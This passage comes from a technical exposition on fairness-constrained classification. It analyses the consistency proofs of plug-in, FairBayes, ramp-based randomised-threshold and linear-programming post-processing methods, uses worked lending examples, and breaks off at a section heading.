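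Chzhen and colleagues add small, shrinking noise to the scores, so the 75 people in group 0 with a score of 0.4 are no longer tied and a threshold can separate them. The method approves about 7/12 of them, which closes the gap, and the error is 35.9%.

The noise Chzhen and colleagues propose is a deterministic function of the applicant's file, so applicants with identical files stay tied. Breaking these ties requires a random draw, as in the method of Xian and Zhao.

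Adding noise to the estimate removes its atoms but leaves those in η. Those 75 people still have the same probability of repaying, so the first assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. Among rules that satisfy equal opportunity exactly and give the same decision to people with the same score and group, the best one approves everyone and has an error of 43%. The noisy rule has a lower error because it randomises.

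The proof still covers this case if we compare the plug-in rule with the best randomised fair rule instead. It uses the continuity of η only to show that R(f*) equals the highest value of g, and this equality holds for the best randomised fair rule whether or not η has atoms. With random noise in the score, the same argument therefore shows that the plug-in rule converges to that rule, which has an error of 35.9% here.

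The first assumption also allows η to have an atom at 1, because it only requires the distribution to be continuous strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the labels in group 1 are perfectly predictable, so that η is always 0 or 1 there, and η is uniform on [0, 1] in group 0. Group 1's true positive rate is 100% until t passes q₁, and 0 afterwards. Group 0's rate is strictly between 0 and 100% for every t above −q₀, and 0 below that, so no t makes the rates equal. The assumption therefore has to exclude atoms at 1, both in η and in the score. A model that cuts off its predictions at 1 can easily produce such an atom.

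### The other three conditions

Suppose that in the worked example the score equals η in group 1 but η² in group 0, so it isn't L1 consistent. The method then chooses t ≈ 0.10, where it estimates a true positive rate of 61% in both groups. The true rate is 61% in group 1 but 47% in group 0. A larger unlabelled sample would make the lender more confident in the estimates without correcting the error.

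The condition that some people have η of at least 1/2 is stronger than necessary. If the ordinary Bayes classifier favours group 1, the gap is positive at t = 0. At t = q₁ the rule approves nobody in group 1, so the gap is zero or negative. Without atoms, the two rates must therefore be equal at some t between 0 and q₁, even if nobody in group 0 has η above 1/2. This argument only requires each group to include some people with label 1, without whom equal opportunity has no meaning. The argument also shows that searching for t from −1 to 1 is enough.

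The same argument closes a small gap in the published proof, which bounds t̃ between −2 and 2 "for the same reason" as the optimal multiplier. That reason would require some scores in each group to be at least 1/2, which none of the assumptions guarantees.

The lower bound κ on the average score simplifies the proof but isn't necessary. If the L1 error goes to 0, the average score in group a converges to m_a, which is positive. The average can fall below m_a/2 only if the L1 error is at least m_a/2, and the probability of drawing a training sample with that much error goes to 0. Since error and disparity never exceed 1, these rare samples don't affect the limit.

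If a lender enforces the bound anyway by raising every score below κ to κ, all those people get the same score, which creates an atom in the score distribution. Replacing each score s with κ + (1 − κ)s avoids this and still adds at most κ to the L1 error.

### One sample or two

Many lenders have only one dataset. Chzhen and colleagues suggest either splitting it at random and ignoring the labels in one half, or using all of it for both stages. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the split, but they reused the data in their main experiments because the datasets were small. They justify reuse informally on the grounds that the two stages estimate separate things. Training estimates how the label depends on the features and group, while the threshold search estimates how features and groups are distributed.

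The two targets are separate, but their estimates are not independent if they use the same data. The proof treats the score as a fixed function when averaging over the unlabelled sample, which is valid only if none of that sample was used to train the model.

Suppose a model memorises its training data, so that its score equals the recorded label for every training record, but is an excellent estimate of η for everyone else. If the features are continuous, new applicants almost never match a training record, so the L1 error is still tiny and the score meets every condition of the theorem. But on the training data every score is 0 or 1, so the estimated true positive rate is 100% in both groups for every t between −q̂₀ and q̂₁. The estimated disparity is therefore 0 throughout that range, and the search cannot distinguish between these values of t. If it returns t = 0, the lender gets the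 ordinary Bayes classifier. In the worked example, that classifier has a gap of 14 percentage points, but the lender estimates it as zero.

Real models rarely memorise their training data this completely, but large neural networks and deep decision trees can come close. Splitting the data randomly avoids the problem but leaves less data for training. Reusing the training data is less risky with a simple model, such as a logistic regression with few features, because its scores on the training data resemble its scores on new people.

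### Fixing the trade-off instead of the disparity

Two other plug-in methods start from similar formulas but have different guarantees. Menon and Williamson proposed the first without proving its consistency, which Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues later proved in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021). Zeng and colleagues introduced the second, FairBayes, in 2022.

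| Method | What the user sets | How it finds the thresholds | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and colleagues | Exact equal opportunity | Search on a separate unlabelled sample | Disparity goes to 0 and error to the fair optimum |
| Menon–Williamson rule | A trade-off weight λ | Directly from λ | A weighted sum of error and disparity goes to its minimum |
| FairBayes | A tolerance δ | Search on the training data | The form of the optimal rule, but not consistency |

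The Menon–Williamson rule minimises a classification risk minus λ times a second risk. For equal opportunity, the second risk measures how poorly the decisions predict group membership among people with label 1, so subtracting it favours decisions that reveal little about the group.

For a particular choice of costs this is the Lagrangian from the duality proof. Let β be group 1's share of all people with label 1. If the first cost weights both kinds of mistake equally and the second has a cost parameter of β, the objective is equivalent to

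R(f) + 2λβ(1 − β) · D(f)

Setting λ therefore fixes the multiplier at t = 2λβ(1 − β), but the resulting disparity depends on the population. In the worked example, exact equal opportunity requires λ ≈ 0.101. With λ = 0.05, the gap in true positive rates is 7 percentage points in favour of group 1, and with λ = 0.2, it is 14 points in favour of group 0. The theorem doesn't cover searching for a λ that meets a given tolerance.

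The algorithm estimates three things from labelled data: η(x), the overall share π of people with label 1, and h(x), the probability that a person with features x and label 1 belongs to group 1. It then computes

γ̂(x) = η̂(x) · [1 − (λ/π̂) · (ĥ(x) − c̄)]

and approves applicants for whom γ̂ exceeds c, where c and c̄ are the cost parameters of the two terms. The formula doesn't require the applicant's group, so the rule can be group-blind. There is no search over thresholds, so the lender doesn't need a second sample.

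Khurana and colleagues show that the regret, the difference between the objective of the fitted rule and its lowest possible value, goes to 0 in probability. They assume that the estimates of η and h are L1 consistent, that the true γ has no atom at c, and that the features have densities bounded above and away from zero. The density assumption, which they describe as a technical convenience, applies only to the group-blind rule under equal opportunity.

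A shorter argument proves the result from L1 consistency alone. The objective is linear in the rule, so its regret is the expectation of |γ − c| restricted to people whom the fitted and optimal rules treat differently. For these people, γ and γ̂ are on opposite sides of c, so |γ − c| is at most |γ̂ − γ|. The regret is therefore at most the L1 error of γ̂. This error can vanish without the density condition because γ̂ multiplies errors in ĥ by η, which weights them by the share of people with those features who have label 1, the people from whom the model learns h.

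The condition on atoms matters because a vanishing regret doesn't determine the disparity when people are tied at the threshold. If there is no atom at c, the fitted rule's true positive rates converge to those of the optimal rule for that λ, so its disparity converges to that rule's disparity.

In this paper, "DP" stands for differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can have only a limited effect on what an algorithm releases, and "DPar" stands for demographic parity. The "DP Plug-in" is a variant that protects each person's group membership. The consistency theorem concerns the ordinary version.

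### FairBayes and its missing theorem

FairBayes lets the user set the tolerance δ directly. For demographic parity, it first trains a model with an ordinary loss, such as log loss. It then uses the thresholds of the fair Bayes classifier, with each group's share of the sample in place of p_a. It moves t away from 0 only as far as needed to bring D̂(t), the gap between the two groups' approval rates on the data, down to δ. D̂ never increases with t, so bisection can find this value.

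Zeng and colleagues prove that the ideal rule has this form, but not that the estimated rule converges to it. Their later Fair Plug-In Rule keeps the two stages and handles a wider class of disparities.

FairBayes uses the training data for both stages, which is risky if the model memorises that data. In the worked example, 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have label 1. If the scores on the training data equal the labels, the approval gap on that data is 10 points for every t below 1/2. With a tolerance of 0, the search continues to t = 1/2, where the thresholds are 1 and 0. The rule would then refuse every new applicant in group 1 and approve every one in group 0. This did not happen in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, who used a small network with 32 hidden neurons. On census income data, the disparity was 0.003 for a tolerance of 0 and 0.078 for a tolerance of 0.08.

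If the lender searches for the thresholds on a separate sample, the method of Chzhen and colleagues supplies the missing proof. Demographic parity makes it easier, because the disparity is within sampling error of the tolerance even if the score is poor, as long as it has no atoms. For the error, the duality argument gives

R(f̂) ≤ R(f*_δ) + 2ε + |t̂| · |D(f̂) − δ| + (sampling error)

when group 1 is ahead. If t̂ is 0, the third term disappears. Otherwise the search has brought the gap on the sample to about δ, so the third term goes to 0 as the sample grows. The rule is then Bayes consistent if the L1 error ε goes to 0.

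Atoms in η remain a problem for FairBayes because its rule is deterministic. People who share an η of 0.4 will usually have estimated scores scattered around 0.4, so a method that randomised only for exact ties would miss them. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues addressed this with FairBayes-DDP+, which checks whether the disparity jumps as the thresholds move and adds an offset around the thresholds for people on the boundary. They prove that its disparity is within the tolerance in the limit and that, under smoothness conditions on η, no method's worst-case fairness-aware excess risk can shrink at a faster rate. The theorem covers demographic parity with two groups.

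## Proving consistency for unconstrained-optimisation methods

A deterministic threshold has to treat tied applicants alike, so plug-in rules have trouble with atoms. Two papers address this by building randomisation into the optimisation problem. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* introduced the method in 2020, and Alabdulmohsin and Lucic revised it in 2021 as the Randomized Threshold Optimizer. Both papers reduce fair post-processing to a search over one or two numbers per group and state a consistency theorem. Neither published proof is complete, but a small repair completes them and gives a faster rate.

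### From constraints to multipliers

The method puts the score s on a scale from −1 to 1, as z = 2s − 1, so that z estimates 2η − 1. Approving a person with probability f changes the expected number of mistakes by −(2η − 1)·f. A lender who trusts the score therefore wants to minimise −E[z·f]. The method adds a penalty with a small weight γ:

(γ/2)·E[f²] − E[z·f]

The fairness rule is demographic parity. Each group's approval rate on the post-processing sample must lie within δ/2 of a common target rate ρ:

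|Ê_k[f] − ρ| ≤ δ/2

Here Ê_k is the average over the sampled members of group k. If every group meets this condition, no two groups' rates differ by more than δ. Once ρ is fixed, the problem splits into a separate problem for each group.

Take δ = 0 and attach a multiplier μ to one group's constraint. For each person in the group, the Lagrangian contains the term

(γ/2)·f² − (z − μ)·f

This is a parabola in f with its lowest point at (z − μ)/γ. Since f has to stay between 0 and 1, the best choice is

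f = 0 if z ≤ μ, (z − μ)/γ if μ < z < μ + γ, and 1 if z ≥ μ + γ

This is the ramp rule, under which the approval probability rises from 0 to 1 over a band of width γ in z, or γ/2 in s.

Substituting the ramp back into the Lagrangian removes f and leaves a function of μ alone, which the lender minimises over all real numbers:

G(μ) = Ê_k[ξ(z − μ)] + ρ·μ

The function ξ(w) is 0 for negative w, w²/(2γ) for w between 0 and γ, and w − γ/2 for larger w. No constraints remain, which explains the title of the 2020 paper. With a positive tolerance δ, G gains the term (δ/2)·|μ|. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic write μ as the difference of two non-negative multipliers and reset either to zero whenever a step makes it negative. Their printed population objective has δ instead of δ/2, but their update rule correctly uses δ/2.

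The slope of G is ρ minus the group's approval rate, so the approval rate equals ρ at the minimum. Stochastic gradient descent searches for this point by drawing one record at a time and slightly adjusting the multiplier μ of that person's group. With ρ = 0.4 and a step size of 0.01, drawing a person the current rule approves raises μ by 0.006, and drawing one it refuses lowers μ by 0.004. The two movements balance when the rule approves 40% of the group.

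### How the ramp handles ties

Without the penalty, ξ(w) would be w for positive w and 0 otherwise. G would then have a kink at every atom, and the approval rate would jump as μ passed each one. With the penalty, the approval rate falls continuously from 1 to 0 as μ rises, so for any target rate there is a μ that gives it exactly.

In the population with three types of people, for example, the best fair rule approves the middle type with probability 7/10 and has an approval rate of 2/5 in both groups, so ρ is set to 2/5. With perfect scores, z is −1, 0 or 1. In the sensitive group, which includes the whole middle type, the ramp's approval probability at z = 0 is −μ/γ, so a probability of 7/10 means μ = −0.7γ. In the other group, any μ between −1 and 1 − γ approves everyone at z = 1 and nobody at z = −1. The method therefore finds the optimal rule exactly for every γ up to 10/7.

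If scores are spread evenly, the ramp slightly reduces accuracy, because some people just above the best threshold are refused and some just below it are approved. In the worked example, with η uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0, the two ramps centre on the fair thresholds of 5/9 and 4/9, and the error rises by 3γ²/128, or about 0.02 percentage points for γ = 0.1.

Ties are common in practice because many neural networks give most people a score near 0 or 1. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic post-processed a pretrained network whose positive rates for men and women differed by 0.40. A deterministic thresholding method reduced the gap to 0.15, and the ramp rule reduced it to 0.02.

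### The target rate ρ

At a tolerance of 0, every group has an approval rate of ρ, so the rule is fair on the sample for any ρ. It is accurate only if ρ is close to the approval rate of the fair Bayes classifier. The 2021 theorem states that a suitable ρ exists, but it doesn't show that the lender will find it.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tune ρ on validation data, choosing from five values: the share of people with label 1, and that share plus or minus 0.05 or 0.1. In the three-type population this share is 1/3, so the nearest value to 2/5 is 0.383. The resulting rule has to refuse one in 24 people with η = 1, and its error is 17.4% instead of 16.7%. More data doesn't remove this excess error, because the grid stays the same.

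In its version for several groups, the 2020 paper fixes ρ at the average output of the original classifier instead of tuning it. Even if the average is taken over predicted probabilities, ρ is 1/3 in the three-type population and the error is 19.4%. The paper's consistency theorem covers this version and compares it with all fair predictors, which may use any common approval rate, so the theorem is false for this version.

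There are three ways to deal with ρ:

- **A finer grid.** Moving ρ by some amount changes at most that fraction of decisions in each group, so the lowest achievable error changes by at most the same amount. If the grid's spacing shrinks to 0 and the validation sample grows, the loss from tuning vanishes.
- **Optimising ρ together with the rule.** Xian and Zhao do this in their linear programme, where the centre of the groups' rates is one of the unknowns. In the notation here, the best ρ is the one at which the multipliers, weighted by the groups' shares of the sample, add up to 0. In the worked example they are 1/9 and −1/9 for two groups of equal size.
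- **Constraining the covariance.** With two groups, the lender can require zero covariance between the decision and group membership, which is the same as exact parity. Both papers include this version, and it has one multiplier and no ρ.

The covariance version is awkward at a positive tolerance because the approval gap it allows depends on the group sizes. The covariance equals the approval gap times the product of the two groups' shares of the population. A covariance limit of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.04 between two equal groups, but it allows any gap if one group makes up 1% of the population.

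### The error bound, term by term

Suppose the lender fits the multipliers on N fresh records, which played no part in training the score. The 2021 theorem states that, for a suitable ρ, with probability at least 1 − α the error of the fitted rule exceeds that of the comparator by at most

E|2η − 1 − z| + 2γ + 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3) + 4√((2K + 2 ln(2/α))/N)

where K is the number of groups. The 2020 bound is the same except that it has 3K in place of 2K.

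Since 2η − 1 − z equals 2(η − s), the first term is twice the L1 error of the score s. This term appears, as in the plug-in bounds, because the method treats the score as if it were η. If it doesn't go to 0, no choice of γ or N makes the method consistent in general.

The second term appears because the method minimises the error plus a penalty, (γ/2)·E[f²]. This penalty lies between 0 and γ/2, so adding it can increase the error of the minimiser by at most γ/2. The proof compares penalised objectives twice and uses the looser bound γ each time.

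**The steepness of the ramp.** The third term comes from a general result about learning algorithms. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define an algorithm as robust if it is possible to divide all potential records into a fixed number of cells, C, so that the loss on a new record is within e of the loss on any training record in the same cell. If the loss is between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − α the average loss on new records differs from the average on the training sample by at most

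e + M·√((2C·ln 2 + 2 ln(1/α))/N)

The square root measures how far the share of sampled records in each cell can differ from the cell's true probability. *Robust* here means stable under small changes in the data, whatever the quality of the score. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists uses of the result from support vector machines to matrix completion.

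The loss in the fair classification problem is −z·f(z), where f is the ramp. The ramp has slope 1/γ, so the loss changes by at most 1 + 1/γ per unit of z. The fairness papers use twice this bound. They divide the interval from −1 to 1 into R pieces of length 2/R, which gives e = 4(1 + 1/γ)/R. Increasing R makes e smaller but adds cells. The papers choose R = N^(1/3), so that for a fixed γ, both e and the part of the error bound that grows with the number of cells shrink like N^(−1/3).

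The papers put R + K under the square root, but the number of cells is R·K, because each piece of the interval must also be divided by group. Xu and Mannor multiply the counts in their own regression example. The printed bound still holds for two groups because its constants are loose enough, but for many groups the N^(−1/3) term needs an extra factor of √K.

The fourth term is the remaining sampling error, which depends on the number of groups and the confidence level. It is small compared with the other terms. With a million records, two groups, γ = 0.2 and 95% confidence, it is 0.01, while the penalty term is 0.4 and the steepness term is 0.56.

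### Choosing γ

Consistency requires every term to go to 0. The penalty term requires γ → 0, and the steepness term, which contains 8/(γN^(1/3)), requires γN^(1/3) → ∞. The ramp must therefore narrow as data accumulate, but more slowly than N^(−1/3). Both papers give a width of N^(−1/6) as an example that works. A width of N^(−1/2) would narrow too fast, because the steepness term would then grow like N^(1/6).

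The main text of the 2020 paper gives the second condition as γN^(−1/3) → ∞. This is impossible because γ and N^(−1/3) both go to 0. The appendix and the 2021 paper have the correct exponent.

The best γ for the bound minimises 2γ + 8/(γN^(1/3)). Setting the derivative to 0 gives γ = 2N^(−1/6), which makes the sum 8N^(−1/6). This drops below 0.1 only when N exceeds about 2.6 × 10¹¹ records, more than thirty times the number of people on Earth. Deciding every case by a fair coin toss satisfies demographic parity and has an error of 50%, so a bound on excess error is useful only if it is below 0.5. With its smaller terms included, this bound falls below 0.5 only at roughly 30 million records, even with perfect scores.

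The method needs far less data than that. The steepness term comes from dividing the scores into intervals, which makes a narrow ramp look hard to learn. A different argument gives a bound without 1/γ. As z rises from −1 to 1, z·f(z) can fall by at most 1 and then rise by at most 2, so its total movement is at most 3, however narrow the ramp. For any function of z with this property, the sample average over group k is within 3·D_k of the population average, where D_k is the cutoff error from the plug-in proof. D_k shrinks like one over the square root of the group's sample size, so the sampling error is of order 1/√N for any γ, and the lender can let γ go to 0 at any rate.

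Alabdulmohsin and Lucic use a similar idea in their proof about disparity, where they show that ramps are no more complex than thresholds for any γ. They don't apply this result to the error bound.

### The feasibility gap

Let f̂ be the fitted rule and f* the fair Bayes classifier. To simplify, suppose the score is perfect, so that the loss −E[z·f] is the error minus a constant. The published proofs go from f̂ to f* through an intermediate rule, f_γ, which minimises the penalised loss over the whole population subject to the fairness constraints. There are four steps:

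1. The population loss of f̂ is at most its sample loss plus sampling error.
2. The sample loss of f̂ is at most the sample loss of f_γ plus γ, because f̂ minimises the penalised loss on the sample.
3. The sample loss of f_γ is at most its population loss plus sampling error.
4. The population loss of f_γ is at most that of f* plus γ, because f_γ minimises the penalised loss on the population.

The second step holds only if f_γ satisfies the constraints of the problem that f̂ solves, so f_γ must be fair on the sample. The fourth step requires f* to satisfy the constraints of the problem that f_γ solves.

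In the 2020 paper, f_γ is optimal for the underlying distribution, so it is fair on the population, but it usually isn't fair on the sample. In the worked example, the rule with thresholds of 5/9 and 4/9 approves exactly 4/9 of each group in the population, but in a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the two approval rates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. At a tolerance of 0, the rule is therefore unfair on almost every sample. When a positive tolerance δ binds, f_γ has a population gap of exactly δ, and its sample gap is above δ about half the time. An unfair rule can have a lower loss than the best fair one, so the second step doesn't follow.

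In the worked example, each unit of gap allowed lowers the error by at most 1/18 of a unit at the fair optimum, so with a sample gap of 2 points, the error of f_γ could be only about 0.1 percentage points below that of f̂. The missing term goes to 0 as the sample grows, so the conclusion can still hold, but the proof has to include the term.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic change the theorem so that the comparator only has to be fair on the training sample. In Appendix B, they define f_γ as the minimiser "subject to the fairness constraints" without specifying whether these apply to the sample or the population. The proof has a gap on either reading.

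If the constraints apply to the sample, the second and fourth steps hold but the third fails. As noted earlier, a rule can be fair only to the sampled people. Such an f_γ is not a single ramp per group, so the robustness bound doesn't cover it, and its sample loss can stay above its population loss. Taken literally, the theorem is false. In the worked example, the comparator has the unconstrained Bayes error of 26.9%, but the fitted rule's error can't converge to anything below 27.2% because its disparity goes to 0. If the constraints apply to the population, the second step fails as it did in 2020.

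The choice of ρ has the same problem. Appendix B sets ρ halfway between the comparator's highest and lowest group rates and asserts that the comparator then meets the sample constraint by definition. This is true if the rates are sample rates, but then ρ varies with the sample, while the theorem states that there is a ρ that doesn't depend on N. If they are population rates, ρ is fixed, but the comparator may violate the sample constraint. Restricting the comparator to rules with one ramp per group would avoid the absurd rule above, but it would leave open whether the best such rule on a sample approaches the fair Bayes classifier, which is what the proof has to show.

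### Closing the gap

The simplest repair is to relax the constraint slightly when fitting the rule. Let ρ be the midpoint of the fair Bayes classifier's highest and lowest group rates in the population, so that each of its group rates is within δ/2 of ρ. Because f* is a fixed rule, chosen without looking at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far its sample rates can stray. With probability at least 1 − α, every group's sample rate is within

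τ = √(ln(2K/α)/(2n))

of its population rate, where n is the number of records from the smallest group. The lender then fits the rule with the constraint

|Ê_k[f] − ρ| ≤ δ/2 + τ

With high probability f* meets this relaxed constraint, so it can be compared directly with f̂ on the sample, without the intermediate rule f_γ. Since the penalty is at most γ/2, the sample loss of f̂ is at most that of f* plus γ/2. Moving from the sample to the population adds the sampling error of f̂, which the bound with D_k controls, and that of f*, which is an average of bounded terms. The relaxed constraint allows an extra 2τ of disparity, which is 0.042 for two groups of 5,000 at 95% confidence and goes to 0 as the groups grow.

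If the lender doesn't want to relax the constraint, the algorithm can stay as it is and the proof can adjust f* instead. If the sample rate of f* in a group is too high, the proof multiplies every approval probability in that group by the same factor below 1. If the rate is too low, it shrinks the refusal probabilities in the same way. The adjusted rule meets the original constraint on the sample. It changes each group's decisions by at most τ on average, and since z lies between −1 and 1, the loss rises by at most τ. Xian and Zhao use this kind of construction to prove their finite-sample theorem, turning the optimal fair classifier into a randomised one that satisfies the sample constraints. Their theorem also covers group-blind rules, for which one group can't be adjusted separately, and its bound on excess risk has a factor of 1/δ.

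| Source of error | Published bound | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Twice the L1 error | Twice the L1 error |
| Penalty | 2γ | γ/2 |
| Steepness of the ramp | 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3) | None |
| Other sampling error | 4√((2K + 2 ln(2/α))/N) | Order √(K/N), up to logarithms |

With the repair, the rule is Bayes consistent under demographic parity if the L1 error of the score goes to 0, γ goes to 0, every group has a positive share of the population, and ρ is correct in the limit. The proof needs no assumption about atoms in η or the score, because f* may randomise and the ramp can meet any target rate. This is an advantage over the deterministic plug-in rules, whose consistency theorem excludes atoms.

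The loss from the penalty is even smaller when the tolerance is 0. All rules that meet the constraint then have the same average approval rate within any given group, so replacing f² with f² − f in the penalty does not change which rule is optimal. Since f² − f lies between −1/4 and 0, the loss is at most γ/8. With γ = 0.2, the largest value that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic try, this limit is 2.5 percentage points, whereas the published term allows a loss of 40.

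### The disparity bound

The error bound doesn't mention disparity, and Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove a separate theorem for it. With probability at least 1 − α, the disparity in the population is at most

δ + 8√(2 ln(eN/2)/N) + 2√(ln(2K/α)/N)

This formula gives the earlier figures for two groups and 95% confidence, an excess of 0.39 at 10,000 records and 0.05 at a million.

The proof applies a concentration bound to the approval rate in each group. That rate is an average over the group's own records, so the bound should use n_k, the number of records from group k, but the paper uses N. This can make the theorem false. Suppose a sample of a million records contains 100 people from the smaller group, and the lender sets that group's threshold to approve 4/9 of them. The true approval rate then typically differs from 4/9 by about 5 percentage points, and the difference exceeds the theorem's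 bound of 0.047 roughly a third of the time. According to the theorem, this should happen at most 5% of the time.

Replacing N with the size of the smallest group makes the bound valid but looser. Using D_k again gives a much tighter bound. The ramp is a non-decreasing function of z with values between 0 and 1, so each group's population rate is within D_k of its sample rate. The disparity of a fitted two-group rule therefore exceeds the tolerance by at most D₁ + D₀.

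| Sample (two groups) | Printed bound | With the smallest group's size | With D₁ + D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from each group | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 500,000 from each group | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 9,900 and 100 | 0.39 | Above 1 | 0.16 |

All these bounds hold for any score, any γ and any ρ, but they assume that the fitted rule meets its constraint on the sample. Whether it does depends on the optimiser.

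### When the optimiser stops early

The disparity theorem assumes that stochastic gradient descent has converged. For a finite run, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic show that after T steps the objective is, on average, within order √(K/T) of its minimum. A nearly minimal objective doesn't guarantee a nearly fair rule. The slope of G is ρ minus the approval rate, and its curvature is at most 1/γ, so when the objective is u above its minimum, the approval rate can miss ρ by as much as √(2u/γ).

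With γ = 0.1 and an excess of 0.001, that is 14 percentage points. In the sensitive group of the three-type population, the same excess puts the approval rate about 11 points off target. A narrower ramp makes this worse, so the optimiser is a better reason than the error bound to keep γ away from 0. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) describes the same trade-off for fair predictions of a number instead of a class, where less smoothing reduces the statistical bias but makes the optimisation less stable.

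For a fixed sample and a fixed ρ, the lender can simply find each group's μ by bisection, to any precision and for any γ, because μ is the group's only unknown and its approval rate never increases as μ rises. Gradient descent is more useful when records arrive one at a time or when several constraints apply to the same people.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, build their proof around the slope instead of the objective. They penalise the rule's entropy, not its square, so that for two classes under demographic parity the ramp becomes a logistic curve:

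f = 1/(1 + exp(−β(z − μ)))

A large β has the same role as a small γ. Each fresh unlabelled record gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the population objective, and any stochastic optimiser can use these estimates to look for multipliers at which the slope is small. The slope measures the violation of the constraints, so a small slope means the rule is nearly fair. The bounds use g, the size of the slope after accounting for the requirement that the multipliers stay non-negative. When group membership and group shares are known, the violation is at most g. The excess error is at most a multiple of g, plus twice the L1 error of the score, plus 2·ln(2)/β.

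Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan compare their rule with any rule that is fair on the population. Their algorithm never solves a problem with sample constraints, so the feasibility gap doesn't arise. Their result requires some rule to satisfy every constraint strictly. A constant rule does this at any positive tolerance, but no rule does at a tolerance of 0, so the theorem doesn't cover exact parity. The factor multiplying g also grows with the size of the multipliers.

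### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

The 2020 paper also presents its method as covering equal opportunity and equalised odds. It treats equal opportunity as parity between the sensitive groups among people whose label is 1, and equalised odds as parity within each label. The fitted rule has separate multipliers for these sets of people, so applying it to a new person requires knowing their label, which is what the rule is meant to predict. The consistency theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable method for either criterion.

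The optimisation still works if the score replaces the missing label. The 2021 appendix derives the ramp for a general weighted constraint, and a single multiplier on Ê[w·f] = 0 gives

f = (z − μ·w)/γ, cut off at 0 and 1

For equal opportunity, the weight w is s/q̂₁ in group 1 and −s/q̂₀ in group 0, with q̂₁ and q̂₀ estimated as in the plug-in method. In group 1 the ramp then starts where s·(2 − μ/q̂₁) = 1, which is the plug-in threshold for equal opportunity. As with the plug-in rule, an inaccurate score can now make the decisions unfair as well as inaccurate, so the disparity bound needs an extra term for the score's L1 error in each group.

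Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan treat equalised odds similarly, building the constraints from the estimated probability of each combination of group and label. Their bound on the violation includes the error in estimating those constraints. Smoothing also handles the case where everyone in one group is tied at the optimum under equalised odds. The squared penalty makes the approval probability in that group a linear function of the score, cut off at 0 and 1, and the two multipliers set its slope and height so that both constraints hold.

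## Hidden group membership, many groups and many classes

Most of the proofs so far assume that the rule can use an applicant's group. The best group-blind rule depends on two unknowns, the regression function and the probability that an applicant with given features belongs to each group.

### One threshold per person

In this setting η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), without the group. Write π_a(x) = P(A = a | X = x) for the membership probability and p_a for group a's share of the population. If a rule approves people with probability f(x), its approval rate in group a is E[f · π_a]/p_a, because each person counts towards a group in proportion to the chance of belonging to it. The approval gap is therefore E[f · w], as in the two-group derivation, but with the weight

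w(x) = π₁(x)/p₁ − π₀(x)/p₀

The duality proof doesn't change, so the best rule approves a person when η(x) > 1/2 + t·w(x)/2. Xian and Zhao write the threshold as an average of group thresholds:

T(x) = π₁(x) · T₁ + π₀(x) · T₀, where T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

If the features reveal the group exactly, this is the group-aware rule. If the features are unrelated to the group, π_a(x) equals p_a for every x, the threshold is 1/2, and there is no gap to close.

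Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large, and half of all applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south. Group 1 makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south. η is uniform on [0, 1] in the north and on [0, 0.8] in the south, and within each area it does not depend on the group. The weight is 1.2 in the north and −1.2 in the south. A threshold of 1/2 approves 50% of the north and 37.5% of the south, so group 1's approval rate is 7.5 percentage points higher than group 2's.

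| Rule | Thresholds | Approval gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes classifier | 0.500 for everyone | 7.5 points | 26.88% |
| Best group-aware rule under exact parity | 0.533 for group 1, 0.467 for group 0 | 0 | 27.00% |
| Best group-blind rule under exact parity | 0.556 in the north, 0.444 in the south | 0 | 27.22% |

Closing the gap reduces accuracy 25/9 times as much when the lender can't use the group, because one in five of the people it refuses in the north belongs to group 0. The correction is meant to help group 0, but these members, who have η = 0.54, lose loans they would otherwise get.

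Equal opportunity works the same way, but the lender has to estimate P(A = a, Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a and has label 1.

### Linear post-processing

Xian and Zhao turn the problem into a linear programme, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Their method, LinearPost, allows any number of groups and classes. The unknowns are f(x, y), the probability of assigning class y to a person with features x, and a target rate q_y for each class. Under demographic parity with tolerance δ, the programme minimises the error

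E[Σ_y f(X, y) · (1 − P(Y = y | X))]

subject to two conditions. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, and for every class y and group k,

|E[π_k(X) · f(X, y)]/p_k − q_y| ≤ δ/2

Each constraint has a multiplier. By complementary slackness, a standard property of linear programmes, the optimal rule can give a person class y only if y minimises

1 − P(Y = y | X = x) + Σ_k π_k(x) · v(y, k)

The number v(y, k) is the multiplier for class y and group k, divided by −p_k. It raises the penalty on a class for groups that would otherwise receive it too often. With two classes, the rule reduces to the threshold T(x), where T_k = (1 + v(1, k) − v(0, k))/2. The printed formula for T_k swaps the two weights, which would move the thresholds the wrong way.

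Suppose a lender predicts whether an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default, with probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The ordinary prediction is "on time". Suppose also that the applicant belongs to group 1 with probability 0.8. Let the weights for "on time" be 0.05 for group 1 and −0.05 for group 0, and the weights for "late" be −0.05 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 0. The adjusted costs are 0.58, 0.57 and 0.85, so the prediction changes to "late".

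LinearPost trains ordinary models for the class and the group, solves the programme on unlabelled records with the models' outputs in place of the true probabilities, and takes the weights from the multipliers. The minimising class must be unique, and adding random noise to the scores ensures this. Equalised odds uses the same programme but treats each combination of group and label as a group. The number of constraints then grows quickly, reaching 3,136 for predicting 28 occupations from biographies with gender as the group.

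The fairness guarantee holds only for the fitted rule. If the lender later shifts the threshold to approve more people, it has to solve the programme again.

### Errors in the membership estimate

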